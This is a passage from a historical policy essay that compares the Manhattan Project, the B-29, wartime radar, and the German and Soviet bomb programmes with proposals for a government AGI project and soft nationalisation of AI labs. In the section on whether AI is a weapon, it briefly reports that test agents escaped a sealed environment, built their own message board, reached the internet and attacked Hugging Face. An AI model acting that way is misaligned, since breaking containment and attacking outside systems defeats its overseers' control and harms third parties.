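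By Rotblat's account, most of the other scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work, and many simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would explode. Makhijani asks how many would have quit in 1943 if they had known that Japan might be the first target. Nobody can answer that, but a walkout that year could have crippled the project, because the scientists had not yet designed a working bomb. By the spring of 1945, when the change of target was obvious, the Army needed them much less.

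### The Interim Committee and the Chicago protests

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, with Truman's approval, and chaired it. Its job was to advise on atomic energy during and after the war. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes, who represented the president. No member was a serving officer, though Groves and General Marshall sat in on important meetings. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a target of military significance. Byrnes urged the members to recommend "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes".

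*Four Days in May*, a historical study of Stimson's part in the decision to use the bomb, finds no evidence that any high-level official considered whether to use it. Officials argued about how, where and when. The soldiers were not solely to blame for the choice of cities. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* traces the assumption that the bomb would be used on a city to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, while the first discussions in Washington were about a military target.

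A Target Committee of officers and scientists, which first met on 27 April, started with sixteen possible target areas in Japan. The summary by Derry and Ramsey (1945), *Target Committee Recommendations*, shows that its members wanted great psychological effect as well as military destruction. They put Kyoto, the old imperial capital, near the top of the list. Stimson removed it and, with Truman's support, kept it off although Groves tried several times to restore it. This is the clearest case of a civilian overruling Groves on the use of the bomb, though Stimson was deciding only which city to bomb.

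The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton. Compton wanted more scientists to take part, so on 2 June he briefed the staff of his Chicago laboratory on the committee's conclusions. The laboratory had finished most of its work, and its staff had time to think about what would follow. A group of seven, chaired by James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate in physics, wrote a reply in little more than a week.

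The Franck Report of 11 June, written mainly by the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, is an argument about the arms race more than about the morality of bombing. The group reasoned as follows:

- The United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic science.
- Without international control, other countries would start an arms race as soon as they learned of the weapon.
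- A surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States the trust it needed for an agreement on control. It should therefore demonstrate the bomb first, somewhere uninhabited.
- If an arms race was inevitable anyway, the country should delay revealing the bomb for as long as possible, to increase its head start.

Franck and his colleagues asked the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). They were right that the secret would not last long, as it was lost after four years. It is much less clear whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement, given how little Stalin and the American government trusted each other.

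Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The scientific panel was already looking for a demonstration that might make Japan surrender, but reluctantly concluded that it could not propose one. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice. Arms Control Wonk (2011) notes that Stimson and Oppenheimer both found the Franck Report unpersuasive. Committee member Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, soon changed his mind and asked Stimson to give Japan some warning.

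The panel was well qualified but hardly independent. Three of its members directed laboratories that were building the bomb, and Fermi was Oppenheimer's associate director at Los Alamos. Nobody with comparable access was assigned to argue the other side.

Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then tried to reach the president directly. He finished a first petition on 3 July and sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether "in the present phase of the war". The final version, dated 17 July, was milder and attracted more support. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. They also wanted him to weigh the responsibility of opening an age of atomic destruction.

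Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, and an assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret. Ord writes instead that Byrnes blocked it. The museum's account is more likely, because the original petition is among the papers of Stimson's assistants in the National Archives. Ord may have been thinking of Szilard's meeting with Byrnes in May. He also writes that Groves later fired many of the signatories.

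Truman had the legal authority to stop the bombing, but it could go ahead without any action from him. Groves drafted the order of 25 July, Stimson and Marshall approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it as acting chief of staff. Under it, the air force could drop the first bomb once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman made no separate decision about Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after that attack, he ordered that nobody use another bomb without his express permission. Groves later described Truman's part as essentially a decision not to interfere with existing plans.

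### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists had much more freedom to decide questions of safety, including one that affected everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group of theorists met in Berkeley to consider bomb designs. Edward Teller, a member of the group, realised that the explosion would be hotter than anything before seen on Earth, and wondered whether it might make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. If each patch of burning air could ignite the next, the fire would spread around the world.

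Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Compton, his superior at the time. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. Bethe and others checked the numbers, found that Teller's assumptions made ignition look too easy, and convinced the group, including Teller, that it would not happen.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow in LA-602, a later report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. A reaction spreads only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They deliberately overestimated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. Even so, the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, stayed above one, so the reaction would always die out. But this factor fell as the temperature rose,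 to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb then planned could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. The physicists estimated that this would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even with a bomb that large, they expected light to cool the air by picking up energy from fast electrons. So the low figure of 1.6 does not mean the first test came close to disaster.

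Even so, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded at the end that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and they called for more work because they lacked good experimental data. They wrote this a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It is uncertain what safety margin the project had calculated before the test. Nuclear Secrecy Blog mentions an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but relies on references to it rather than the report itself.

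It isn't clear who outside the project heard about the danger that the test might destroy the world. Groves knew by July 1945, since he complained in his memoirs that Fermi was taking bets on whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. A reader commenting on Nuclear Secrecy Blog, citing Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, wrote that there is no historical evidence that the scientists ever took the question to civilian authorities. In Germany, by contrast, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, discussed a similar worry about a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, who joked about it.

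Ord credits the scientists with checking at all, but objects to the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos predicted a five-megaton explosion and got one three times as large because it had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. He argues that if good physicists could make that mistake with more time and knowledge, nobody could put the chance of a serious error in 1942 below one per cent.

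The comparison is only partly fair. At Castle Bravo the scientists were trying to predict the size of the explosion, whereas those who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air assumed the worst and still got a reassuring answer. But the 1954 error came from overlooking a reaction, and a pessimistic assumption about one reaction does not protect against another that nobody has considered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, removed the doubt about the physics by calculating that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

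### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The laboratory was less careful with dangers that everyone there understood. Two scientists died in criticality accidents, in which nuclear material unexpectedly starts a chain reaction and releases a burst of radiation. Both were working by hand with the same ball of plutonium.

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, aged 24, was stacking metal bricks around the plutonium ball to find out how close it was to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the ball. He was working late, against the rules, with only a security guard in the room, when he dropped the last brick onto the pile. He died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its procedures and required at least two people for such experiments.

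On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin, an experienced Canadian physicist, was showing colleagues how to lower a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the plutonium ball. He held the beryllium open with a screwdriver instead of using spacers to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin pulled the beryllium away within about a second, which probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and switched to remote control.

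Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's happened nine months later, so wartime haste is a poor explanation for either. The Army still ran Los Alamos, but it did not enforce safety in the laboratory as strictly as it enforced secrecy. The rule introduced after Daghlian's death dealt with working alone, which had little to do with how Slotin died.

### Congress takes the bomb from the Army

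The bombing of Hiroshima ended most of the secrecy about the project's existence, so the Army could no longer settle the project's future in private. War Department lawyers had already drafted an atomic energy bill for the Interim Committee, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. Under the May-Johnson bill, nine part-time commissioners would appoint a full-time administrator with very wide powers. Serving military officers could hold any of these posts, and scientists who broke the security rules could go to prison for years.

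May at first gave the bill a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it, mainly because they wanted a law quickly. Many younger scientists were furious because they feared that the Army would run nuclear research permanently and that they could go to prison for talking about physics. Groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos sent members to Washington, where they lobbied senators, briefed journalists and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Szilard and Urey testified against the bill. Truman, who had at first supported it, backed away.

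Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill in December that proposed a commission of five full-time civilians. He had to accept changes after newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, which made senators more worried about secrecy. They added a Military Liaison Committee, so that the armed forces could question the commission's decisions, and made the secrecy rules stricter, with a possible death penalty for the worst cases of spying. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

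The scientists lost in the summer of 1945 and more or less won a year later. Their arguments were not much better by then, but they could make them to the public and Congress instead of sending them up through Groves.

Civilian control changed less than many of its supporters had hoped. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the Army's main contractors, and a military officer headed its weapons division. The commission did keep physical custody of the bombs for several years, and in 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the military. But presidents and Congress wanted weapons, so the commission mostly made weapons. The US stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs when the commission took over to more than 15,000 nuclear weapons by 1960.

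### What the history suggests for AI

Ord wrote his study partly as a guide for people developing AI. He thinks shutting the scientists out of policy was a large mistake, since they did much of the best early thinking about atomic weapons while politicians spent little time on it. He would have asked them for written advice that leaders were free to ignore. For the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, he proposes a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group to redo the analysis independently. He also argues that if Soviet spies could get secrets out of Los Alamos within months or a couple of years, an AI developer cannot count on a long lead over its rivals to work on safety, and has to do that work alongside everything else.

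The first two proposals fit the evidence well. The panel that advised on a demonstration and the group that checked whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere were both made up of people who were building it. But non-binding advice would probably not have changed the outcome in 1945, because the Interim Committee received the Franck Report and rejected its recommendations.

A writer for Common Dreams goes further, concluding that scientists have considerable influence and agency, and a duty to use it. They did have influence in the campaign against the May-Johnson bill, but during the war it was greatest in getting the project started. Einstein, who signed the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

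Groves could not have known in early 1944 whether Germany had a bomb project, and this is the main difficulty in drawing lessons from the story. Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that "knowing" is a matter of degree. Groves had a real argument, because failing to find evidence of a German project did not prove that there wasn't one. But he could also use that uncertainty to justify almost anything, and even with his memos it is very hard to tell whether he was doing so.

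Ord judges that racing Germany was reasonable on what people knew at the time, and he warns readers not to treat the history as a map. But he also writes that Bohr's plan had little downside because the Soviets already had the secrets through their spies, which Roosevelt and Churchill didn't know. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they found policymakers "muddling through" more often than following a grand strategy. They also concluded that technical experts may play a critical role but need to be politically savvy, and that secrecy may do harm.

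## How typical was it of wartime weapons programmes?

The Manhattan Project was one of many large weapons programmes in the Second World War. The United States spent more on the B-29, the bomber that later carried the atomic bombs to Japan, and let civilian scientists direct much of its work on radar. Germany's uranium project never came close to producing a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, after four years of intense effort under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief.

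| Programme | Who set the requirement | Who built it | Rival efforts at once | Approximate cost | Did it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt and a few senior officials | The Army, with companies and universities | Four or five ways of making the explosive | $2 billion | After Germany's surrender, but before Japan's |
| B-29 bomber | Officers of the Army's air arm | Boeing, Bell and Martin | A second bomber, the B-32 | $3 billion, including nearly 4,000 aircraft | Yes, after long delays |
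| MIT Radiation Laboratory | Civilian scientists, advised by the armed forces | The laboratory and electronics companies | Over 100 radar systems, plus separate Army, Navy and British work | $107 million for the laboratory; over $3 billion for all US military radar | Yes |
| German uranium project | At first the Army, which soon lost interest | University and research institutes | At least two competing reactor groups | $2 million | No |
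| Soviet bomb project | Stalin | Scientists, state industry and prison labour under Beria | Separate teams on the same problem | No agreed figure; at least 330,000 people took part | Too late for the war, but years before American intelligence expected |

The costs of the Manhattan Project and the B-29 are only roughly comparable. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls the B-29 the most expensive defence research project of the war, but much of the money went on manufacturing the aircraft.

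### The B-29

The idea for the B-29 came from inside the Army. Donald Putt, a captain at Wright Field in Ohio, drew up requirements for a bomber with a longer range and a heavier load than any before it. In January 1940 the Army asked manufacturers for designs, and Boeing, Lockheed, Douglas and Consolidated replied. Ortensie, in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*, writes that the bids disappointed the Army because the companies had all paid too little attention to armour, leak-proof fuel tanks and gun controls. All four tried again. The Army preferred Boeing and Lockheed, but Lockheed chose to give up bombers and specialise in fighters. Consolidated received a contract for the rival B-32.

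The Army's airmen had their own reasons for wanting a big bomber. In 1936 a War Department study advised against long-range bombers, partly because an offensive weapon did not fit a national policy of defence. But General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the air arm from 1938, hoped to make it a separate service. Prichard (2022) writes in *A case study in modernization* that Arnold saw the B-29 as a chance to show the public what air power could do. A military customer can therefore bring its own interests to a programme, separate from those of its contractors.

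Arnold ordered the B-29 into production long before it first flew. By September 1942, the month of that flight, the Army had contracts for 1,644. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the gamble was more with scarce materials and factory space than with money, which was plentiful. One B-29 airframe needed as much material by weight as eleven P-51 fighters. Boeing could not make enough aircraft alone, so Bell and Martin also built them, in new factories that the government paid for.

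The engines often failed or caught fire. In February 1943 a burning prototype crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing everyone aboard and 20 people on the ground. Investigators found that the engines were defective and that the manufacturer's quality control was unacceptable. Army engineers later blamed some other engine faults on pressure to deliver on time.

In January 1944, 97 B-29s came off the production line, but only 16 were serviceable. Arnold went to Kansas in March and found the programme "void of organization, management, and leadership". He put a general in charge on the spot, and contractors had to stop all other work until they had found the missing parts. About 150 bombers left for Asia by the end of April. In June, 68 took off on their first raid on Japan's home islands. Of these, 47 reached the target, where they did only slight damage, and seven were lost.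 The B-29 became much more effective once the United States had captured the Mariana Islands, which were within range of most of Japan and easier to supply than the first bases in China.

This military programme had a powerful general behind it, the highest priority and experienced manufacturers, yet it was almost too late to be used in the war. The Manhattan Project had similar advantages, and its delays at Oak Ridge and Hanford suggest that it could also have been too late.

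### Radar under civilian direction

Radar finds distant ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. In September 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which made compact, precise radar possible by producing powerful microwaves. Alfred Loomis, a Wall Street millionaire with a private physics laboratory, led a microwave committee for Bush's research organisation. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, his committee and the British visitors worked out the basic structure of the American programme in three weeks.

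The Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn under Lee DuBridge, a civilian physicist. Its name was deliberately misleading. The laboratory started research several months before MIT had a final contract, and it grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff by 1945.

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Bush's organisation chose what to work on. Ideas could come from its own scientists, the armed forces or an allied government. A specialist section turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, a cost and a list of possible contractors. A committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, sometimes on the spot if the request was urgent. The Army and the Navy each had a representative on the committee, but civilian scientists set the priorities.

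The laboratory's scientists at first expected to hand working models to manufacturers and move on, but few companies knew how to make radar. Firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device and draw up plans, and the scientists often followed the device to the production line.

Companies also bargained over patents. Bush's committee first wanted to decide who would own them, and several firms refused to sign. Under the compromise, a company had the first right to patent its inventions, and the government could use them free of charge for defence, though the committee had wanted free use for all government purposes. The committee kept control of patents from large university programmes, including the one at MIT. DuPont's decision to give up its patents was therefore unusual.

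Radar was ready early enough to affect most of America's war. It helped the Allies find German submarines in the Atlantic and, later, bomb through cloud and darkness. According to Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*, the laboratory's staff used to say that the atomic bomb may have ended the war but radar won it. They were biased, but radar did have several more years than the bomb to affect the war.

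The laboratory's success shows that a large weapons programme did not need a general in charge, though there is some evidence that it needed some kind of central direction. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) compares radar and atomic research in four countries and concludes that central coordination helped. Germany had too many competing agencies working on radar, and its navy hid a good early-warning set from the air force. Japan's army and navy each ran their own radar and atomic programmes. But scientists led two of the successful central bodies in this comparison, Bush's organisation and Britain's Tizard Committee.

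Radar was arguably easier for civilians to manage, because existing electronics firms could make it once they had learned how. No industry existed for separating uranium or producing plutonium, and the Army may well have been the right choice to build one. The case for military command therefore rests on the need for huge construction works in a hurry, which not every weapons programme requires.

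### Germany and the race with one runner

German scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the country's physicists formed a research group, the Uranium Club, in April 1939, six months before Roosevelt set up his committee. The German Army soon took over the work. By early 1942 its ordnance officers had decided that fission would not help to end the war in the near future, and they passed the project to the Reich Research Council, which oversaw civilian research.

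The German project never had a leader like Groves. Several institutes shared the work, and their directors largely set their own objectives. Heisenberg and another physicist, Kurt Diebner, led separate reactor groups that competed for the same small supplies of uranium and heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and helps sustain a chain reaction. The German post office also paid for some nuclear research. The total budget was about 8 million reichsmarks, roughly one-thousandth of what the Americans spent. The last German reactor, in a cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch, held about 1.5 tons of uranium and never sustained a chain reaction.

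The study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the failure partly to Hitler, who dismissed the project and gave it little support. This is probably true, but the physicists had not given him much reason to support it, since they didn't promise a bomb in time for the war.

From 1942 the Americans were therefore racing against a country that was barely trying to build a bomb. Their mistake affected how they built their own as well as how urgently. According to Gross and Sampat, the military argued that even a short delay could be catastrophic because Germany was probably working on a bomb too. This was one reason the scientists backed all four production methods at once (five if graphite and heavy-water reactors are counted separately). If American leaders had known how little Germany was doing, they might have picked one or two methods and waited for better data.

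Work continued at full speed after Goudsmit's findings in late 1944, so the mistake alone does not explain why the project kept going to the end.

Underestimating a rival was dangerous too. At the start of the war the Germans were confident they led the British in radar. The British assumed German science was highly competent and kept preparing for the next advance, and Germany fell behind. German physicists made a similar mistake about the atomic bomb. When Heisenberg and several colleagues, then prisoners in an English country house, heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

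### The Soviet bomb under Beria

Unlike the Americans, the Soviets were right about their rival. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that Western scientists had begun secret work on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies confirmed it. Stalin approved a small project, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as its scientific director, but gave it overwhelming priority only after Hiroshima.

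In August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of the Soviet bomb project. Beria had run the NKVD, the ministry that controlled the secret police and the prison camps, since 1938. He left that post at the end of the year but kept control of the bomb project. He could obtain almost anything it needed, including tens of thousands of prisoners, who mined uranium and built the plants.

Beria trusted neither his scientists nor his spies. He sometimes gave two teams the same problem without telling either about the other and, if their answers differed, brought them together to argue. He also used the stolen American information to check the scientists' work. The scientists had ideas for a more efficient bomb, but he insisted on copying the American one because it was known to explode. The copy worked, and in 1951 the scientists tested a design of their own that was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

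Dissent was dangerous in the Soviet programme. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria did not understand science or respect scientists. The next year he lost his posts, and for several years he lived in near-isolation at his country house. Rotblat, by contrast, could leave Los Alamos and start a new career in Britain, despite the suspicion he faced.

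The Soviet case does not show that police control is a good way to run science. Beria's scientists had a detailed description of a working bomb and, unlike the Americans, knew from the start that one was possible. Soviet search teams had also found them uranium in occupied Germany, which by the Soviets' own account saved at least a year. Without these advantages, the same organisation might have taken much longer.

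Beria's methods could also produce original designs. In August 1953, weeks after his arrest, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb that its scientists had largely designed themselves while he was in charge. Fear had made them cautious about the first bomb and ended some of their careers, and many prisoners suffered far worse, but the programme still achieved its goal. Its history therefore gives little reason to expect that a harsh or secretive AI programme would fail for those reasons alone.

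### The programmes people forget

The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked, but studying only successful crash programmes can't show how often such programmes succeed. The successful ones had plenty of money, strong leaders and a sense of urgency, but some failed programmes had these things too.

The B-32 bomber is a little-remembered failure. The Army ordered nearly 2,000 as insurance in case the B-29 failed. Experts at the government's aeronautical research agency had predicted in 1942 that the B-32 would not work, which greatly annoyed its maker, Consolidated. The company had built only 118 by the end of August 1945, and 15 saw combat. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* defends the gamble because progress in heavy bombers always involves some failures. That is a fair defence of buying insurance when nobody knew whether the B-29 would work, but it also means that any assessment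 of how well such programmes do should count the B-32.

Medicine had a similar case. Bush's organisation backed two routes to penicillin, growing it in mould and making it chemically. Some of the chemists promised results in months but failed, while companies learned to grow penicillin in enormous quantities. Gross and Sampat report a claim that the chemical route slowed the successful one, because firms hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless. The chemical research helped chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s, but it didn't help the wounded in 1944.

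The Manhattan Project also had failures, which are easy to overlook because other methods succeeded. Its leaders abandoned the centrifuge, and heavy-water reactors did not supply the plutonium for its bombs. If the leaders had relied on the centrifuge alone in 1942, the project would probably be an obscure example of wartime waste. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, so a crash programme can fail even when the idea behind it is good, if the engineering isn't ready.

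The table at the start of this section has the same problem. Four of its five programmes worked, but historians have written far more about these five than about most others, so the table doesn't show that 80 per cent of crash programmes work. The people who ran the programmes also shaped the record. Gross and Sampat warn that accounts by Bush's colleagues may reflect what those colleagues wanted from science policy after the war.

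*Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) argues that Bush's wider research effort is a better model than the bomb for some modern problems. Bush's effort spent about $536 million, roughly a quarter of the cost of the bomb, on more than 2,500 contracts covering dozens of problems, so it could tolerate many failures. It is a less selective example than the Manhattan Project because it includes failures as well as successes. But it too is famous partly because it did well and its side won the war. A fair estimate of the odds of success would have to include the programmes that governments started in a hurry and then quietly closed.

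## Does the comparison hold for AI?

Past crash programmes are a guide to AI only if building AGI is a similar kind of job. People who call for an AI Manhattan Project tend to assume that the goal is clear, the state would start and own the work, and the product is mainly a weapon. They also tend to assume that a government can guard the key materials and keep the work secret, and that the main thing missing is money. Most of this was roughly true in 1942, but much less of it is true of AI in 2026. Some of the differences weaken the case for a state project, while others only change what it would look like.

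Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology recur in these works. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Hatz still thinks the analogy is worth studying, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

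### How would anyone know it was finished?

Bush's scientists knew what they were trying to make and had a simple test of whether it worked. They also understood the basic physics by 1942, so they could divide the remaining problems among laboratories and factories.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how one could tell that AGI had reached the same stage. They borrow the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can split it into parts and work on them in parallel. If the US government had spent 40 per cent of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, the surface area was much larger. Levin and Maas call this stage a runway, meaning that the main theory is done and an enormous budget can cut the remaining work to a few years.

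They suggest six signs that AGI is on the runway:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems that would add up to AGI.
- They know how far performance improves with more computing power, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare scientific talent.
- There are several ways round each likely obstacle, and teams can try them in parallel.
- Experiments give quick results.
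- Labs and governments act as if they could put far more money to use.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still some way off, partly because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have afforded it. That reason no longer holds, because the companies now spend on the assumption that money produces progress, and they have good evidence that it has done so far.

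They could still be wrong about how much work remains. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what people would now call AGI, and it badly misjudged how close the goal was. The first sign on the list is also still weak, because researchers haven't agreed on which sub-problems make up AGI or how to test whether they have built it.

The lack of an end point also matters for strategy. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, while the value of AI rises continuously. Groves could stop when he had a bomb, but the head of an AI project could always ask for another year and a better model, and Congress would find it hard to prove that the job was done. A government could reduce this problem by choosing a narrower target, such as a system that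 can do the work of an AI research team, but people would argue about that test too.

Groves also had a war to win. Nobody is fighting a comparable war now, though supporters of a state project would say competition with China is urgent enough. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, wants to give the US government more "space and time" to deal with threats from advanced AI. That aim is nearly the opposite of a crash programme's, which is to spend money to save time.

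I think this is the most serious weakness in the comparison, because the fixed goal did much to limit what Groves could do with his power.

### Who starts the work, and who owns it?

The US government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs, whereas AI companies raised their own money and own their models. Mint's October 2026 column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two efforts "polar opposites" for this reason.

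The contrast is real, but the columnist overstates it. Émigré scientists such as Szilard brought the idea of the bomb to the government and had to push it to start. The columnist also writes that the government understood the science it was paying for, but only a few officials did.

Critics of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI science programme, make a similar point. An opinion writer in the South China Morning Post argued that America had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". A commentator for CAFE, a legal affairs publisher, contrasted a government-owned bomb, built for a war Congress had declared, with a platform whose commercial terms were still unsettled. The word "tenant" goes a little far, because the Energy Department owns the supercomputers at its laboratories, though not the leading models.

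Private ownership can also be an argument for more state control. Gibbons compares the heads of the AI labs with the US president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the head of an AI lab answers to investors. Gibbons concludes that all the companies need public oversight and regulation, which would involve much less state control than a state laboratory.

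The AI companies' size makes a takeover much harder than it would have been in 1942. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) says the difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is political economy. He quotes a colleague's remark that winding down the wartime project would not have crashed the stock market. Seizing or closing the leading AI labs today might well do so. Officials also found the bomb project hard to stop, but they feared Congress rather than the markets.

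### Soft nationalisation

For these reasons, some AI governance researchers think a full takeover is unrealistic. They expect what they call soft nationalisation, in which the government gradually gains control over the labs through many separate measures without owning them.

These researchers see outright nationalisation as a last resort, for three reasons. First, American officials tend to believe that competition produced the country's lead in AI, so they would be reluctant to end it by taking over the labs. Second, a takeover would be difficult, both legally and practically. Some of the leading labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight in court to keep it. Third, the government can probably get most of what it wants by less drastic means. It could station inspectors inside the labs, as it does at nuclear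 power plants, approve their customers, license their largest training runs, or put its own people on their boards.

Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well:

- **Control over customers.** In June OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about twenty organisations, and the US government approved each of them, according to Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*. The executive order behind this arrangement is voluntary on paper.
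- **Ownership stakes.** The government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 in return for subsidies it had already promised. OpenAI's executives have discussed giving it 5 per cent of their own company, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat*.
- **Compulsion.** The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This law lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical goods. SoylentNews quotes a Fortune editor's view that using it would have been "a sort of soft nationalization".

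The first two accounts come from commentators who are hostile to the companies and are retelling other people's reporting, so the details should be treated with some caution.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this doesn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI, because "we control which models we deploy." Under soft nationalisation, it is therefore still unsettled who decides what the most advanced systems are for.

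The theory is so broad that almost any increase in government involvement would seem to confirm it, from a reporting rule to merging the labs into a federal agency. It is most useful as a reminder that the state can gain a great deal of power over AI without anyone announcing a Manhattan Project.

### Is AI a weapon?

An atomic bomb has almost no use except as a weapon, but a single AI model can write software, help a student with chemistry or look for weaknesses in a power company's network.

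One critic of Aschenbrenner accepts most of his forecasts about the power of AI but denies that a government project must follow. The critic points to electricity, which spread quickly, gave countries that had it a huge advantage, and became essential to every army, yet never needed a Manhattan Project. The same is true of steel, computing and the internet. Governments buy these widely available technologies from private industry and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the plans for a B-2 bomber.

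Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into something dangerous. In 2024 it seemed to take a lot. Aschenbrenner himself reported that GPT-4 could solve only about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real programming tasks, while the coding agent Devin, which puts extra software around a model, solved 14 to 23 per cent. If the extra software provides most of the capability, a government can protect that software and leave the general models alone. The critic concedes that governments would fight to keep control of a single system that could carry out any task on command.

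Models have since moved some way towards that second case, and a general model now seems closer to being a weapon than it was in 2024. Before the attacks of July 2026, OpenAI thought it was testing its agents in a sealed environment. Gibbons describes how the agents set up their own message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their task.

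The electricity argument is still a good reason not to nationalise the whole industry. Hospitals, banks and software firms now use these models, and a government that withdrew them all from public use would lose much of the benefit. But the argument is weaker against strict state control of a few of the most capable models, or of versions without the usual safeguards.

### Can a government guard the ingredients?

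In the 1940s the hardest part of building a bomb was producing the uranium-235 or plutonium. A spy could steal the design, but his government still had to build huge plants to make the material, which it could then guard behind a fence and weigh.

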